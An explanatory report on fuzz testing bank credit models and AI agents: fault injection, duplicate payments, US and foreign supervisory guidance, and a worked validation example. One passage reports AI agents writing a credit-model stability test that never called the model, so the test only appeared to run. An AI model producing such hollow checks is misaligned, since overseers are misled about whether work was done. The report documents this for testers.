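| Conflicting records | Two systems hold different addresses for a customer | The agent sends no card until someone has resolved the conflict |
| Empty result | A sanctions search fails and returns an empty list | The agent does not treat the customer as cleared |

*ReliabilityBench* (2026) tests AI agents with both altered requests and tool failures. It rewords a request, changes date formats or adds distracting details, and makes some tools time out or return partial results.

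Mazumder and Lia's tool makes failures replayable by running the agent normally, storing every tool response, and then rerunning the agent with the same responses except for one that it deliberately changes. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) instead injects faults at random, but uses a fixed random seed so that the faults are comparable across systems. Each step has its own chance of a fault, so longer tasks have more faults on average. At 10% per step, a five-step task has a 41% chance of at least one fault, so testers should compare agents on tasks of the same length.

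Agents cope much better with visible errors than with plausible wrong data. Kraishan ran 1,920 trials with six models and injected one fault into most of the trials. When a tool returned an error message, the agents treated it as a problem 91.3% of the time. When it returned a believable wrong value, they did so 58.8% of the time. When the tool had worked properly, they still reported a problem in 26.8% of trials. Instructing the agents to check every result made no measurable difference, but Kraishan tried this on only one pair of models.

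Mazumder and Lia found the same weakness. The five agents they tested passed between 77 and 105 of 120 scenarios, and did worst when data was stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty. In one scenario, an agent was asked for India's current population and its tool returned the 2011 census figure. Three of the five agents presented that figure as current, although the tool's response included the year. Both studies used small or older models, so the exact rates may not apply to the best current models.

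A tester should check whether an agent could have discovered a data error before blaming it for using the bad data. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can have the same fault and outcome even though only one agent later saw evidence that contradicted the false value. If every system the agent could consult showed the false value of $12,000, the failure is in the bank's data controls.

Checking only the final decision can also miss differences in how the agent reached it. In *DFAH-Bench*, Terra made the same tool calls, with the same inputs and results, only 52% of the time, and Sonnet only 45%. Sonnet escalated one data error in all three runs. In two, it had found a record of 50 similar cases, but in the third it had searched for a slightly different phrase and found nothing.

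The agent's own log may also be incomplete. Khatchadourian deleted the same tool calls from every record of a case, and the records still matched perfectly. A tester should therefore compare the agent's log with the tools' own records.

### Was the payment made twice?

The simplest remedy for a time-out is to try again. Automatic retries raised the pass rate for time-outs from 3 in 10 to 10 in 10 on the weakest agent Mazumder and Lia tested. Retries are harmless for balance lookups but may send a payment twice.

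Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested this problem with alerts, support tickets and case records instead of payments. Xu interrupted the software that carries out an agent's actions, for example by crashing it just after an action had taken effect, and counted the actions in the target system's own records. In 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests, each of three simpler designs repeated the action 117 times, while a design with full safeguards never did. In 100 trials where the confirmation was lost or delayed instead, the simpler designs each repeated the action 66 times, and the design with full safeguards again never did.

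The rates of 117 in 200 and 66 in 100 depend on the mix of actions, so they do not predict how often a bank would pay twice. In the trials with lost or delayed confirmations, the simpler designs repeated every alert and ticket update. They never repeated a change to a case's status, because the target system checked the current status first and rejected the second request. The study also reused only 24 basic cases, so its trials were far from independent.

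The main safeguard against repeats is an identifier that stays the same when the software retries a request, so the target system can recognise the second copy and ignore it. A payment system needs this because the amount and recipient are not enough to identify a duplicate. A customer may intend to send the same person $50 twice in one day.

Preventing duplicates does not show whether the action happened. Xu kept the identifiers but switched off the step that checks the target system after a failure. No action was repeated, but in all 100 crash trials the software could not determine whether the action had taken place. A bank in that position could not tell a customer whether the rent had gone out. The check for "exactly one payment" also covers this risk, because it fails when there is no payment.

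With the full safeguards, the software ran at about a seventh of the speed of the simplest design. A bank may accept this slowdown for payments but not for routine lookups.

Xu's trials replayed recorded model responses, so no model reacted to the faults. A live agent might respond to a time-out by sending a new payment request with a new identifier, which the target system would not recognise as a duplicate. A bank should therefore repeat the test with the live agent and a simulated payment system, and count the payments in that system's ledger.

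## What do bank supervisors say about this kind of testing?

From 2011 to April 2026, US supervisors advised banks to change a model's inputs slightly, vary several of them at once, and try extreme values. This advice covers much of what a fuzz test does, though supervisors never called it fuzzing. The guidance that replaced it describes testing only in general terms and excludes generative AI and AI agents.

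### The 2011 guidance

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, wrote the earlier guidance with the Federal Reserve. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's number for it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many state banks, adopted it in 2017 with technical changes, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

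Supervisors' advice on sensitivity analysis comes closest to fuzz testing. The OCC (2011) told banks to make small changes to a model's inputs, where appropriate, and check that the outputs stayed within an expected range. It warned that a model may be unstable if a slight change to an input moves the output much further than expected. The table matches this advice and two related points to the parts of a fuzz test.

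| Advice in 2011 | Equivalent in a fuzz test | Example on the credit-card model |
|---|---|---|
| Make small changes to inputs and check that outputs stay within an expected range | Perturbations, with an oracle for excessive change | Add NT$100 to the September bill |
| Vary several inputs at once to find unexpected interactions | Mutations of several fields in the same record | Raise the September bill and lower the latest payment |
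| Try a wide range of inputs, including extreme values, to find where the model becomes unstable or inaccurate | Inputs at the edge of the data envelope and beyond it | Set the September status to ten months late |

The supervisors called the tests in the last row "model stress testing", which is different from economic stress testing.

The "expected range" serves as the oracle, but the supervisors did not specify how wide it should be or what counts as a small change, so each bank had to choose its own threshold and perturbation budget. Prakash and colleagues faced the same choices in their robustness test and found no general rule for either.

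The 2011 advice also covered changes to a model's parameters, which are the numbers inside it. Fuzz tests don't usually change these. In the simple income model described earlier, a tester could change the weight on income from 0.02 to 0.021, and the predicted risk for an applicant who earns NT$50,000 a month would fall from 18.2% to 17.5%. This works well for a formula with a few weights, but a large tree ensemble has thousands of parameters, and changing them one at a time would reveal little. The consultancy Protiviti (2026) notes that the original guidance was implicitly based on traditional statistical models, which are generally easier to interpret.

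### How much testing did it call for?

The 2011 text does not mention random generation or set a number of tests. A bank could therefore have followed the wording on sensitivity with very little work. Suppose a validator took one typical client from the Taiwanese data and moved each of the 23 fields one step up and one step down. That takes 46 predictions. Changing every pair of fields, in all four up-and-down combinations, takes another 1,012. The validator could then report that the bank had varied inputs singly and together, but would not have tested the model on the other 29,999 clients.

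Other parts of the guidance would have made such a limited test hard to justify for an important model. The supervisors wanted more rigorous validation for more complex and material models. They also warned that a single test is rarely enough and told developers to document the purpose, design and results of their tests.

In its passage on validation, the OCC said only that banks "benefit from" trying extreme values. The passage on development, which also appears in the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), was firmer, saying that developers should evaluate extreme inputs to identify "any boundaries of model effectiveness".

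Supervisors gave malformed inputs less attention. In their guidance, they told banks to verify that their data remained accurate and complete, and to control and log changes to the code that runs a model. Those checks address the kind of error Equifax made, but they apply to real data and code and don't involve testing with deliberately malformed records.

If a test showed that a model might be unstable in some circumstances, the OCC expected management to consider changing the model, relying on it less, limiting its use or developing a new approach. Hall suggested, for example, that a bank whose model gave unreliable predictions for clients more than two months late could send those clients to a case worker. The bank was then supposed to watch for clients near the two-month limit and repeat the sensitivity tests periodically.

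The supervisors placed sensitivity analysis under conceptual soundness, which suits it better than outcomes analysis, where Sudjianto and Zhang later put their noise tests.

### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter text, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models and the model risk booklet in its examiners' handbook.

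The new text contains no reference to sensitivity analysis, robustness, stress testing or extreme inputs.

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes to inputs | Check that outputs stay within an expected range | No specific advice |
| Several inputs changed together | Look for unexpected interactions | No specific advice |
| Extreme inputs | Find the limits of the model's performance | No specific advice |
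| Examples of developers' tests | Accuracy, robustness, stability, and behaviour over a range of inputs | Tests on held-out and later data, comparison of alternative methods, and assessment of data quality and inputs |
| How often to review a model | At least once a year | Depends on the model's purpose, method and changes, among other things |

Two phrases in the new text come close to describing fuzz testing. The Federal Reserve lists a "critical assessment of data quality, relevance, and inputs" among possible tests, and a validator could reasonably include perturbed inputs in such an assessment. It also mentions "outlier analysis" as a form of outcomes analysis. Real clients whose outcomes differed sharply from the model's predictions would make good seed inputs, but studying them is different from perturbing them.

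A validator can still justify a fuzz test on general grounds, because the agencies expect validation to identify a model's errors and limitations and to clarify its appropriate use. They also say that more complex and material models need more rigorous testing. The case for perturbation tests is therefore much stronger for a boosted-tree model used to decide most of a bank's card applications than for a small model used for internal planning.

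Since April, though, validators have not been able to quote the supervisors' warning about large changes in outputs. Suppose a test shows that adding NT$100 to a client's bill raises the predicted risk from 12% to 45%, and the developer dismisses this as a curiosity. The validator now has to show how many clients are affected and how many lending decisions would change. This is a better argument than quoting the warning, but it takes more work, and a validator with little standing in the bank may find it harder to win.

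In *SR 11-7 vs. SR 26-2*, the consultancy Sia Partners advises banks to use the change to adjust their validation cycles and documentation, but does not think they need a complete redesign. SR 26-2 gives banks that already run perturbation tests no reason to stop.

### Which banks and systems does it cover?

The agencies expect the 2026 guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The FDIC's version of the older guidance set the threshold at $1 billion for the banks it supervises. Neither threshold is absolute. The new guidance may still be relevant to a smaller bank if it has many complex models or does business that community banks usually don't. For example, it could well be relevant to a $10 billion lender that uses a neural network to approve all its loans.

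The definition of a model is also narrower and now excludes software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. Many of the checks that stop a bad application before it reaches a credit model are software of this kind, so a fuzz test of the whole system includes some parts that the guidance covers and some that it does not. A blank repayment status does the same damage whichever part lets it through, but the agencies leave controls for the excluded parts to the bank's own risk management.

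The guidance also covers models that a bank buys from a supplier, even when the supplier keeps the code and data secret. The agencies say that sound practice includes understanding a supplier's model and monitoring how it performs. Perturbation tests suit these models well if the supplier's contract allows them, because the tester only needs to send records and read the predictions.

The agencies also say that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", but a footnote adds that supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore could not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance by skipping a test. But if an unstable model led the bank to misprice loans badly, the missing test could be part of the evidence that the bank had managed the risk poorly.

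### The exclusion of generative AI

The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI in a footnote, calling both "novel and rapidly evolving", but did not define either term. A customer assistant that writes replies is clearly generative. A language model that reads a complaint and returns one of ten labels is harder to categorize, because it uses the same technology but its output is like an ordinary classifier's.

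The exclusion changed less than it seems, because the 2011 guidance already covered only models with quantitative outputs. A language model that estimated a borrower's risk would have counted as a model, but one that summarised a document arguably would not. For methods outside the definition, the 2011 guidance called for "a rigorous control process" without describing one. In 2026 the agencies similarly said that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for excluded systems.

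A language model can now fall outside the guidance even when it returns a number. If a bank replaced a boosted-tree model with a language model that produced a probability of default for the same applicants, the guidance would exclude the replacement, although its errors could cost just as much.

In April the agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" about model risk management and banks' use of AI. Banks and the public can comment in response to such a request, but it imposes no duties. A month later the agencies had still not issued it, according to the law firm Orrick (2026).

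The Federal Reserve was also reconsidering its approach. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, said that "it is necessary to determine whether our framework is appropriate" in order to support innovation, according to PYMNTS's *Fed Prepares New Playbook to Support Bank AI Adoption*.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published a framework for its own examiners on banks' use of "super intelligence". This is a new official label for AI in general, although the term usually means AI far more capable than people. The OCC cites an executive order published in October and defines super intelligence as the technologies that US law previously called artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". A neural network that scores credit-card clients would therefore count.

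However, the OCC points examiners to the April guidance for models that are neither generative nor agentic. The new framework is mainly for systems that the guidance excluded, such as a customer assistant or an agent that makes payments.

The OCC's supervisory framework sets no expectations for banks. The OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. A bank that knows which points its examiners may raise will probably prepare for them anyway. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, recommends the framework to banks for insight into those points.

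Testing is one of the framework's sixteen components. The OCC places it under "assurance", meaning evidence that controls continue to work. According to Morrison Foerster, the appropriate range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how material the use of AI is. A payment agent would warrant wider and more frequent tests than a tool that drafts internal memos.

Several other components also bear on fuzz testing:

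| Component | Point for examiners to consider | Use in a fuzz test |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | A bank may document which actions a system can take and when a person must review them | The document supplies business rules for the oracle |
| Model risk management | Validation may need to allow for outputs that vary between runs | Control runs measure that variation |
| Performance monitoring | Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause material harm, as well as average performance | Generated inputs can produce rare events before customers do |
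| Operational resilience | A bank may test how it detects, contains and recovers from failures | Injected time-outs and false data test each of these steps |

The point about rare events goes further than anything in the April guidance. An agent can have excellent average accuracy and still occasionally pay a bill twice, and fault injection is one of the few ways to find this out in advance. However, the OCC applies the point to monitoring a system in use, so extending it to testing before launch is an inference.

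The OCC also suggests classifying systems by the harm they could do, regardless of how sophisticated they are. It says a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions, for example, could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal text. The April guidance, by contrast, excludes rule-based software from its definition of a model. The November approach is more useful for a bank deciding where to fuzz first, because a duplicated payment costs the same whether a language model or a simple script sent it.

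The wording of the OCC's framework is permissive throughout. Banks "may" document, assess and test. The OCC plans to update the framework regularly. It applies only to OCC examinations, so it does not cover state banks supervised by the Federal Reserve or the FDIC.

### Rules outside the United States

Supervisors elsewhere have generally kept AI within their rules on models or written separate rules for it.

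In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks permitted to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs, so it can cover a language model that writes text. The 2011 and 2026 US definitions both require quantitative outputs.

Canada's banking supervisor published the final version of its Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect in May 2027. It applies to all federally regulated financial institutions, without an asset threshold like the American one, and explicitly covers AI and machine learning. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions, covering generative AI and AI agents.

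The EU has gone furthest by putting robustness into law. Article 15 of its AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those from interaction with people or other systems. Where appropriate, they must also include security measures against inputs designed to make the model err, which are the inputs a directed search looks for. Systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness count as high-risk, but those that detect financial fraud do not.

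Article 15 does not prescribe a particular test or pass mark, so an EU bank has to choose its own budgets and thresholds, as an American bank does. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for credit-scoring systems to December 2027.

### Less box-ticking, or too little direction?

Supporters of the lighter US approach argue that the old framework did not fit newer systems. An opinion article in American Banker says that applying it rigidly to language models created uncertainty about compliance and slowed careful deployment. The article supports the exclusion but criticises the agencies for leaving these models without a replacement framework. It argues that examiners will still ask how a bank tests its AI, and the bank will have no agreed standard to refer to.

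The same article notes that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, classed SR 11-7 as a rule under the Congressional Review Act, although the agencies had called it guidance. The article warns on this basis that SR 26-2 may also carry more weight than its label suggests. The warning is only partly convincing. The Act requires agencies to send their rules to Congress, and the auditor's finding does not show how strictly examiners enforced SR 11-7. SR 26-2 also includes an explicit promise not to criticise non-compliance.

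Other critics stress that banks must still manage the risk. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, another opinion article, argues that attackers target banks heavily and that AI has spread faster than traditional governance can adapt. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, accepts that generative AI may need other tools but considers the core principles of model risk management "a good starting point".

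Practitioners have already shown that the old principles can be adapted. The tests with misspellings and synonyms that Bhattacharyya and colleagues proposed directly apply the 2011 advice on small input changes. The expected range of outputs is harder to adapt, because a summary has no numerical value. This difficulty is a better reason to write new advice for text than to have none.

For credit models, the case for detailed guidance is weaker than it first appears. A bank could have satisfied the 2011 wording on sensitivity with 46 predictions for one client, and naming a test can encourage banks to do only the minimum. But Prakash's group and Sudjianto and Zhang, who had worked in bank model risk while the 2011 guidance was in force, developed robustness tests that go far beyond that minimum. Detailed guidance therefore did not prevent good testing, although they might have developed the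 same tests without it.

The change is most likely to hurt banks with little expertise of their own. A large bank with machine-learning specialists can design a perturbation test without a supervisor's prompting, but a mid-sized bank that buys its credit model from a supplier may not know such tests exist. Its validator would at least have learned from the 2011 text to change the inputs and watch the outputs.

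## How does a validation team plan, judge and act on a fuzz test?

A hypothetical US bank wants to use a boosted-tree model to decide credit card applications. The model predicts each applicant's risk of default, and the bank will refuse anyone whose predicted risk is above 15%. The bank expects 100,000 applications a year. All the figures are invented, but validators could follow the same steps with most credit models.

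### Who runs the tests, and when?

The developers test first, while the model is still easy to change. Sudjianto and Zhang recommend starting validation during development, as long as independent reviewers then examine the developers' work critically. One reason for the independent review, according to the April guidance from the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and the OCC, is that developers and validators may have different incentives.

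The validators repeat the developers' test and then extend it. ValidMind, which supplies validation software, recommends a similar order in its credit scorecard example. The validator checks the developers' work on data quality, reproduces their results, adds tests of stability and robustness, and compares the model with alternative (challenger) models.

At the hypothetical bank, the developers called the model directly and reported that small input errors changed the decision for 0.8% of applicants. The validators send their test applications through the whole production system, including the code that prepares the inputs.

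The bank saves all failing inputs and reruns them whenever it retrains the model, releases new code or receives data in a new format, and otherwise once a quarter. It stores the rule each input broke as well as the old prediction, because retraining will change nearly every prediction slightly. It also tests a fresh sample of recent applicants each quarter, since rerunning the old failures cannot reveal a new fault.

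### How much testing does a model need?

The answer depends on the model's materiality. The bank sorts its models into three tiers.

| Materiality | Example | Fuzz testing |
|---|---|---|
| High | The card model | Full random test by developers and validators, directed search, quarterly reruns |
| Medium | A model that decides which late payers to call first | Smaller random test by developers, which validators review |
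| Low | A model that forecasts calls to a branch | Check for invalid outputs when the model changes |

Without tiers, a large bank could not manage the work. Risk.net, a trade publication, surveyed 44 banks for its 2026 *Model Risk* study and found that one large US bank had between 2,500 and 4,999 models. If a full test took one validator a week, testing 2,500 models would take that person about 50 years. Risk.net's *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say* suggests that many banks still put too much effort into the bottom tier.

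A model can also move between tiers. If the bank starts using its call-order model to decide whose cards to block, a mistake will harm customers much more, and the model will need the full test.

### Choosing applicants and variants

The validators draw 5,000 past applicants at random and make 100 variants of each, so the model scores 500,000 variants as well as the 5,000 originals. A tree ensemble can do this quickly, but directed search is slower. The evolutionary search that Ghamizi and colleagues used took about nine minutes per request, so running it on all 5,000 applicants would take a month. The validators run it on 200 of them, which takes 30 hours.

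The team could have used 500 applicants with 1,000 variants each for the same number of scorings, but the sample would have contained only about 40 people with short credit histories, too few to measure their failure rate well.

The number of variants affects the result too. Suppose 1% of the possible small errors would change an applicant's decision. A test with 100 variants has a 63% chance of including at least one of those errors, while a test with 10 has a 10% chance. The bank can therefore compare failure rates only between tests with the same number of variants.

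### Setting the budget from real errors

The perturbation budget should reflect the errors found in real applications. The bank measures these errors by comparing 2,000 past applications with payslips, card issuers' records and corrected credit reports.

| Field | Errors in past applications | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | 95% of figures were within 4% of the payslip | Up to 4% either way |
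| Card balances | 95% were within 6% of the issuer's figure | Up to 6% either way |
| Length of credit history | 95% were within one month of the corrected report | One month either way |
| Number of late payments | 0.3% of files had the wrong number | No change in the main test |

For each variant, the validators draw one error for each of the first three fields from the measured errors within the budget, so small errors are as common in the test as in real files. Larger errors, such as an annual income entered in the monthly field, belong in the separate tests of malformed inputs.

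The validation team leaves late payments out of the main test because one more late payment reflects a real difference in risk, so the model may be right to change its decision. In a separate run, the team adds or removes one late payment and reports the effect without setting a pass mark.

If the bank asked for payslips mainly when an income looked doubtful, the audit sample contains more errors than usual, so the budget is too large. A random sample of applications would avoid this.

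### Fixing the pass marks before the run

Sudjianto and Zhang advise banks to measure what could go wrong and set limits on acceptable risk. The validators and the managers who will use the model agree on these limits before anyone sees a result, because a lenient limit is easy to justify afterwards.

| Oracle | What counts as a failure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid output | No number, or one outside 0 to 1 | No failures |
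| Changed decision | At least one of an applicant's 100 variants gets a different decision | At most 2% of applicants, and at most 3% in any segment named in the plan |
| Excessive change | A variant moves the predicted risk by more than 10 percentage points | At most 0.5% of applicants |
| Wrong direction | Higher income alone raises the predicted risk by more than half a point | At most 0.1% of applicants, in a separate run |

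The managers set the 2% limit by comparison with the bank's existing scorecard, a logistic regression, which changes its decision for 0.9% of applicants in the same test. They will accept a higher rate, up to that limit, in return for better predictions. This is a business judgement, and another bank could reasonably choose 1%.

The validation team also decides in advance what to do if the model narrowly fails. Awadid and Robert's *On Assessing ML Model Robustness* describes a process from Confiance.ai, a French research programme on trustworthy AI. The process starts with a maximum tolerable deviation for a given strength of perturbation. If the model clearly exceeds that limit, the tester reports the failure and stops. If the model only just exceeds it, the tester can weaken the perturbation until the model passes.

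A validation team can weaken the perturbation to find where the model becomes reliable, but a pass at the weaker level should not replace the original failure. If the card model fails with income errors of 4% and passes with 2%, the report should give both results. The model has still failed, because the bank knows that errors of up to 4% are common.

The validators also check the test itself by running it on a copy of the model with a planted fault. This can expose a test that never calls the model and so can't find faults in it. In one example from *Agentic AI Systems Applied to tasks in Financial Services* (2025), AI agents validating a credit model wrote code to test its stability under extreme conditions, but the code did not use the model's predict function. An agent corrected the code after a comment pointed this out.

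### The result: 1.2% overall, 9% for short histories

The validators run the test and split the results by length of credit history. They also run the old scorecard on the same variants, with its cut-off set to approve the same share of applicants.

| Credit history | Applicants | Decisions changed by the new model | Decisions changed by the old scorecard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under two years | 400 | 36 (9%) | 8 (2%) |
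| Two years or more | 4,600 | 24 (0.5%) | 37 (0.8%) |
| All | 5,000 | 60 (1.2%) | 45 (0.9%) |

The overall rate is within the 2% limit, but the rate for short histories is 9%, three times the 3% limit. With 400 applicants, the margin of error on that rate is about three percentage points at 95% confidence, so chance does not explain the failure.

The overall rate also depends on who applies. If an advertising campaign raised the share of applicants with short histories from 8% to 20%, the overall rate would rise to 2.2% and exceed the limit, even though the model had not changed.

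Any model with a cut-off, however smooth, will change some decisions when its inputs change slightly. For example, an applicant with a predicted risk of 14.9% is one small error away from refusal. The scorecard shows roughly how many changes to expect for this reason. The new model is steadier than the scorecard for applicants with longer histories but much less steady for those with short ones, so the problem is specific to applicants with short histories.

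The groups may differ partly because people with short histories are more often near the cut-off. To check this, the validators look only at applicants whose original risk was between 10% and 20%, a range that includes all 60 failures. It contains 120 people with short histories, of whom 30% failed, and 460 others, of whom 5% failed. Being near the cut-off explains part of the gap, but within this range people with short histories are still about six times as likely to fail.

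### Choosing the segments

People with short credit histories were an obvious segment to name in the plan. For *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) linked credit reports for 50 million US consumers with mortgage records and found that a widely used credit score predicted default less well for minority and low-income mortgage applicants, with AUCs about 7% and 9% lower than for other applicants. Differences in the credit files, such as few loans or few years of history, explained roughly half of the gap. They measured accuracy rather than stability under small errors, but when a model has little information about a person, its output may well depend too heavily on the few details available.

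Software can suggest other segments. ValidMind's "weak spots" test splits each field into ranges and flags any range where a measure such as accuracy falls below a preset threshold. The *Resilience* page of PiML's guide describes a method that groups similar clients into up to ten clusters and looks for the one where the model performs worst.

The choice of ranges can hide a problem. If the bank had used one range for all histories under five years, that range would have included another 1,100 people with a failure rate of 0.5%. The combined failure rate would have been 2.8%, and the model would have passed.

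Using many narrow ranges can produce false alarms. One failure among 25 people is a rate of 4%, and a validator who examines 50 small groups will probably find some above the limit by chance. The bank therefore applies pass marks only to the segments in the plan. If another group exceeds the limit, the validators test it again with new applicants before recording a finding.

### Weighting failures by their consequences

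Counting applicants with any changed decision overstates how often real decisions would change, because a real application contains only one set of errors. The 60 failing applicants had an average of 20 variants each in which the decision changed, or 1,200 of the 500,000 variants. At that rate, ordinary errors would change about 240 of the year's 100,000 decisions.

The validators examine the largest jumps first because some of these changes cost the bank much more than others. Suppose a default costs the bank $3,000 and the bank breaks even on applicants with a 15% risk of default. If an applicant's true risk is 14.8% and an error raises the prediction to 15.2%, the bank refuses the applicant and loses about $6 in expected profit. If the true risk is 24% and an error lowers the prediction to 12%, the bank approves the applicant and loses an average of $270.

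A wrong refusal harms the applicant, who doesn't get the card, as well as the bank. The validators therefore also report how many applicants had their original application approved but a variant of it refused. If most of these applicants share a protected characteristic, the bank may also have a discrimination problem.

### Tracing the cause

In one of the largest jumps, an applicant's predicted risk rose from 12% to 24% when the credit history fell from 12 months to 11. The validators trace it in four steps:

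1. They replay the saved input on the same version of the system. If the result differs, something outside the input has changed, such as the software or a random setting.
2. They check whether a real applicant could have this record and whether the oracle is right to call the result a failure.
3. They compare the values they sent with the values that reached the model.
4. If those values are correct, they change one field at a time to find which one causes the jump, and compare the prediction with the outcomes of similar clients.

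The third step reveals the fault. The production code rounds the history down to whole years, so 11 months becomes 0. The model also uses 0 to mean "no credit history". The developers' version of the code kept the months, so their direct test missed the fault.

The validators trace all 36 failures among people with short histories.

| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 20 | The production system rounds the history down to whole years |
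| Model | 10 | The risk rises, falls and rises again as the card balance grows |
| Faulty test | 4 | A variant has a history of 11 months and an oldest account of 12 months |
| Data | 2 | The credit report for the original applicant lists the same loan twice |

The validators correct the faulty test and rerun it on everybody. Deleting the four failures would not be enough, because the same mistake may also have created impossible variants that passed.

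The rounding fault affects more people than the 20 who failed the test. A five-month history is also rounded to 0, and changing it by one month still gives 0. The prediction therefore stays the same, and the test misses the error. The validators count every applicant with less than a year of history and find 150 in the sample, or 3%. At that rate, the model would wrongly score about 3,000 applications a year.

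For the ten failures in the model itself, the team can search for similar reversals without using random noise. Chandra and colleagues built a program that could handle most of the tree ensembles they tried within about an hour and a half, including some with 1,000 trees. They also proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and a search on a large model may not finish.

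### From failure to recorded finding

The validators write a formal finding for each cause of failure, because listing failures in a spreadsheet does not get them fixed. Informa Connect, which runs industry conferences, recommends that a finding on an AI system include the version of the test set, the model's configuration, the range of results, the worst failures and the consequences. Most of these items also apply to a credit model.

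| Entry | The rounding fault |
|---|---|
| Fault | Production code treats histories under 12 months as no history |
| Evidence | 20 saved applicants, with the versions of the test, code and model |
| Extent | About 3,000 applications a year |
| Severity | High, because the model could refuse creditworthy applicants |
| Owner | The manager of the application system, by name |
| Deadline | 30 days, and before the model goes live |
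| Interim control | None needed while the model is not in use |
| Closing test | Both versions of the code pass the same values to the model for 5,000 new applicants |

The owner of a finding has to be someone who can change the faulty part. The developers own the finding about the model, but they cannot repair the production code. The validators should not repair either one, since they will have to judge the result.

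The bank might start using the model before the repair if the need were urgent. In their April guidance, the FDIC and the other agencies accept that a bank may sometimes use a model before validation is complete, with limits on its use or closer monitoring. The bank would then need an interim control for the finding, such as having a person review every applicant with a short history.

A finding also needs a rule for what happens if the owner misses the deadline. Risk.net's study found that many banks do not document failure plans for their most important models. It also found that banks, including some large lenders, often have strong validation before launch but only ad hoc escalation when a model later breaches its limits.

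### Choosing a repair

The rounding fault needs a correction to the code. The ten failures in the model leave the bank with more choices.

| Repair | What it can fix | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Input checks | Missing, malformed or contradictory records | Delays for honest applicants whose unusual records are correct |
| Monotonic constraints | Predictions that move in the wrong direction | Some accuracy, if the true relationship is not monotonic |
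| Regularisation | Jumps that come from noise in the training data | The model may miss real differences between clients |
| Retraining with more or altered records | Errors where the model had few examples | Data collection, and a complete new validation |
| Referral to a person | Individual cases where the prediction is unreliable | Staff time, slower decisions and human inconsistency |
| Limits on use | Groups or products for which the model is unsuitable | Lost business, or a second model to maintain |

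Monotonic constraints would remove the reversals, although upward jumps could still change some decisions. Input checks would not help here, because every variant is a plausible application.

*What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) provides the best evidence on how much these constraints reduce predictive performance. It compares constrained and unconstrained boosted trees on five public datasets. Each range in the table covers three software libraries. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so an increase means worse predictions.

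| Dataset | Training records | Fields constrained | Fall in AUC | Rise in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 0.3% to 0.8% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.0% to 2.9% | 12.7% to 13.0% |
| German credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | −0.5% to 1.1% | −0.7% to 1.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.1% to 0.5% |
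| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.0% to 0.1% | −0.2% to 0.1% |

These changes are relative, so a 1.1% fall would take an AUC of 0.780 to about 0.771, a small loss for most lenders. But on the Polish data, the Brier score worsened far more than the AUC, so a validator who checked only how well the model ranked companies would have missed most of the deterioration.

Koklev concludes that constraints reduce model performance most on smaller datasets where they cover many fields. The Polish dataset is the only clear example. The German dataset is much smaller but had few constraints, and the changes in performance on it were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Koklev also trained each model on a single split of the data, so the error margins do not include the variation from training on different records.

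Retraining the model may help applicants with short credit histories less than the bank hopes. Blattner and Nelson found that training separate models for disadvantaged groups barely reduced the gap in accuracy, because the problem lay mainly in the information in their credit files. Adding new information, such as rent payments, might help more than retraining.

The bank expects 8,000 applicants a year with short histories. Referring all of them, at 15 minutes each, would take 2,000 hours, about a full-time job. A more precise rule is to run the fuzz test on each live application and refer it only if at least one of its 100 variants gets a different decision. At the 1.2% rate, that would be 1,200 cases and 300 hours a year. The system would have to score every application 101 times, which takes little computing for a tree ensemble but may be too slow or expensive for a larger model.

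### Why every repair needs a retest

A repair can create a new fault. Suppose the bank limits the new model to applicants with at least 24 months of history and uses the old scorecard for everyone else. An applicant with exactly 24 months who loses one through a reporting error now moves from one model to the other. If the two models disagree, the decision may change because of the repair.

A repair can also be incomplete. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* reports that defences reduced many of the effects of perturbed inputs but did not remove them all. Explanations for predictions often became unstable before the usual performance measures did. A retest should therefore check whether both the decision and the main reason for a refusal stay the same.

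The bank corrects the code and retrains the model with a constraint on card balances. The validators rerun the saved failures and test 5,000 new applicants, since the developers may have tuned the model to pass the old cases. In the new sample, the decision changes for 2% of people with short histories, compared with 9% before. The AUC falls from 0.780 to 0.772. The model now passes, and the managers accept the loss of accuracy.

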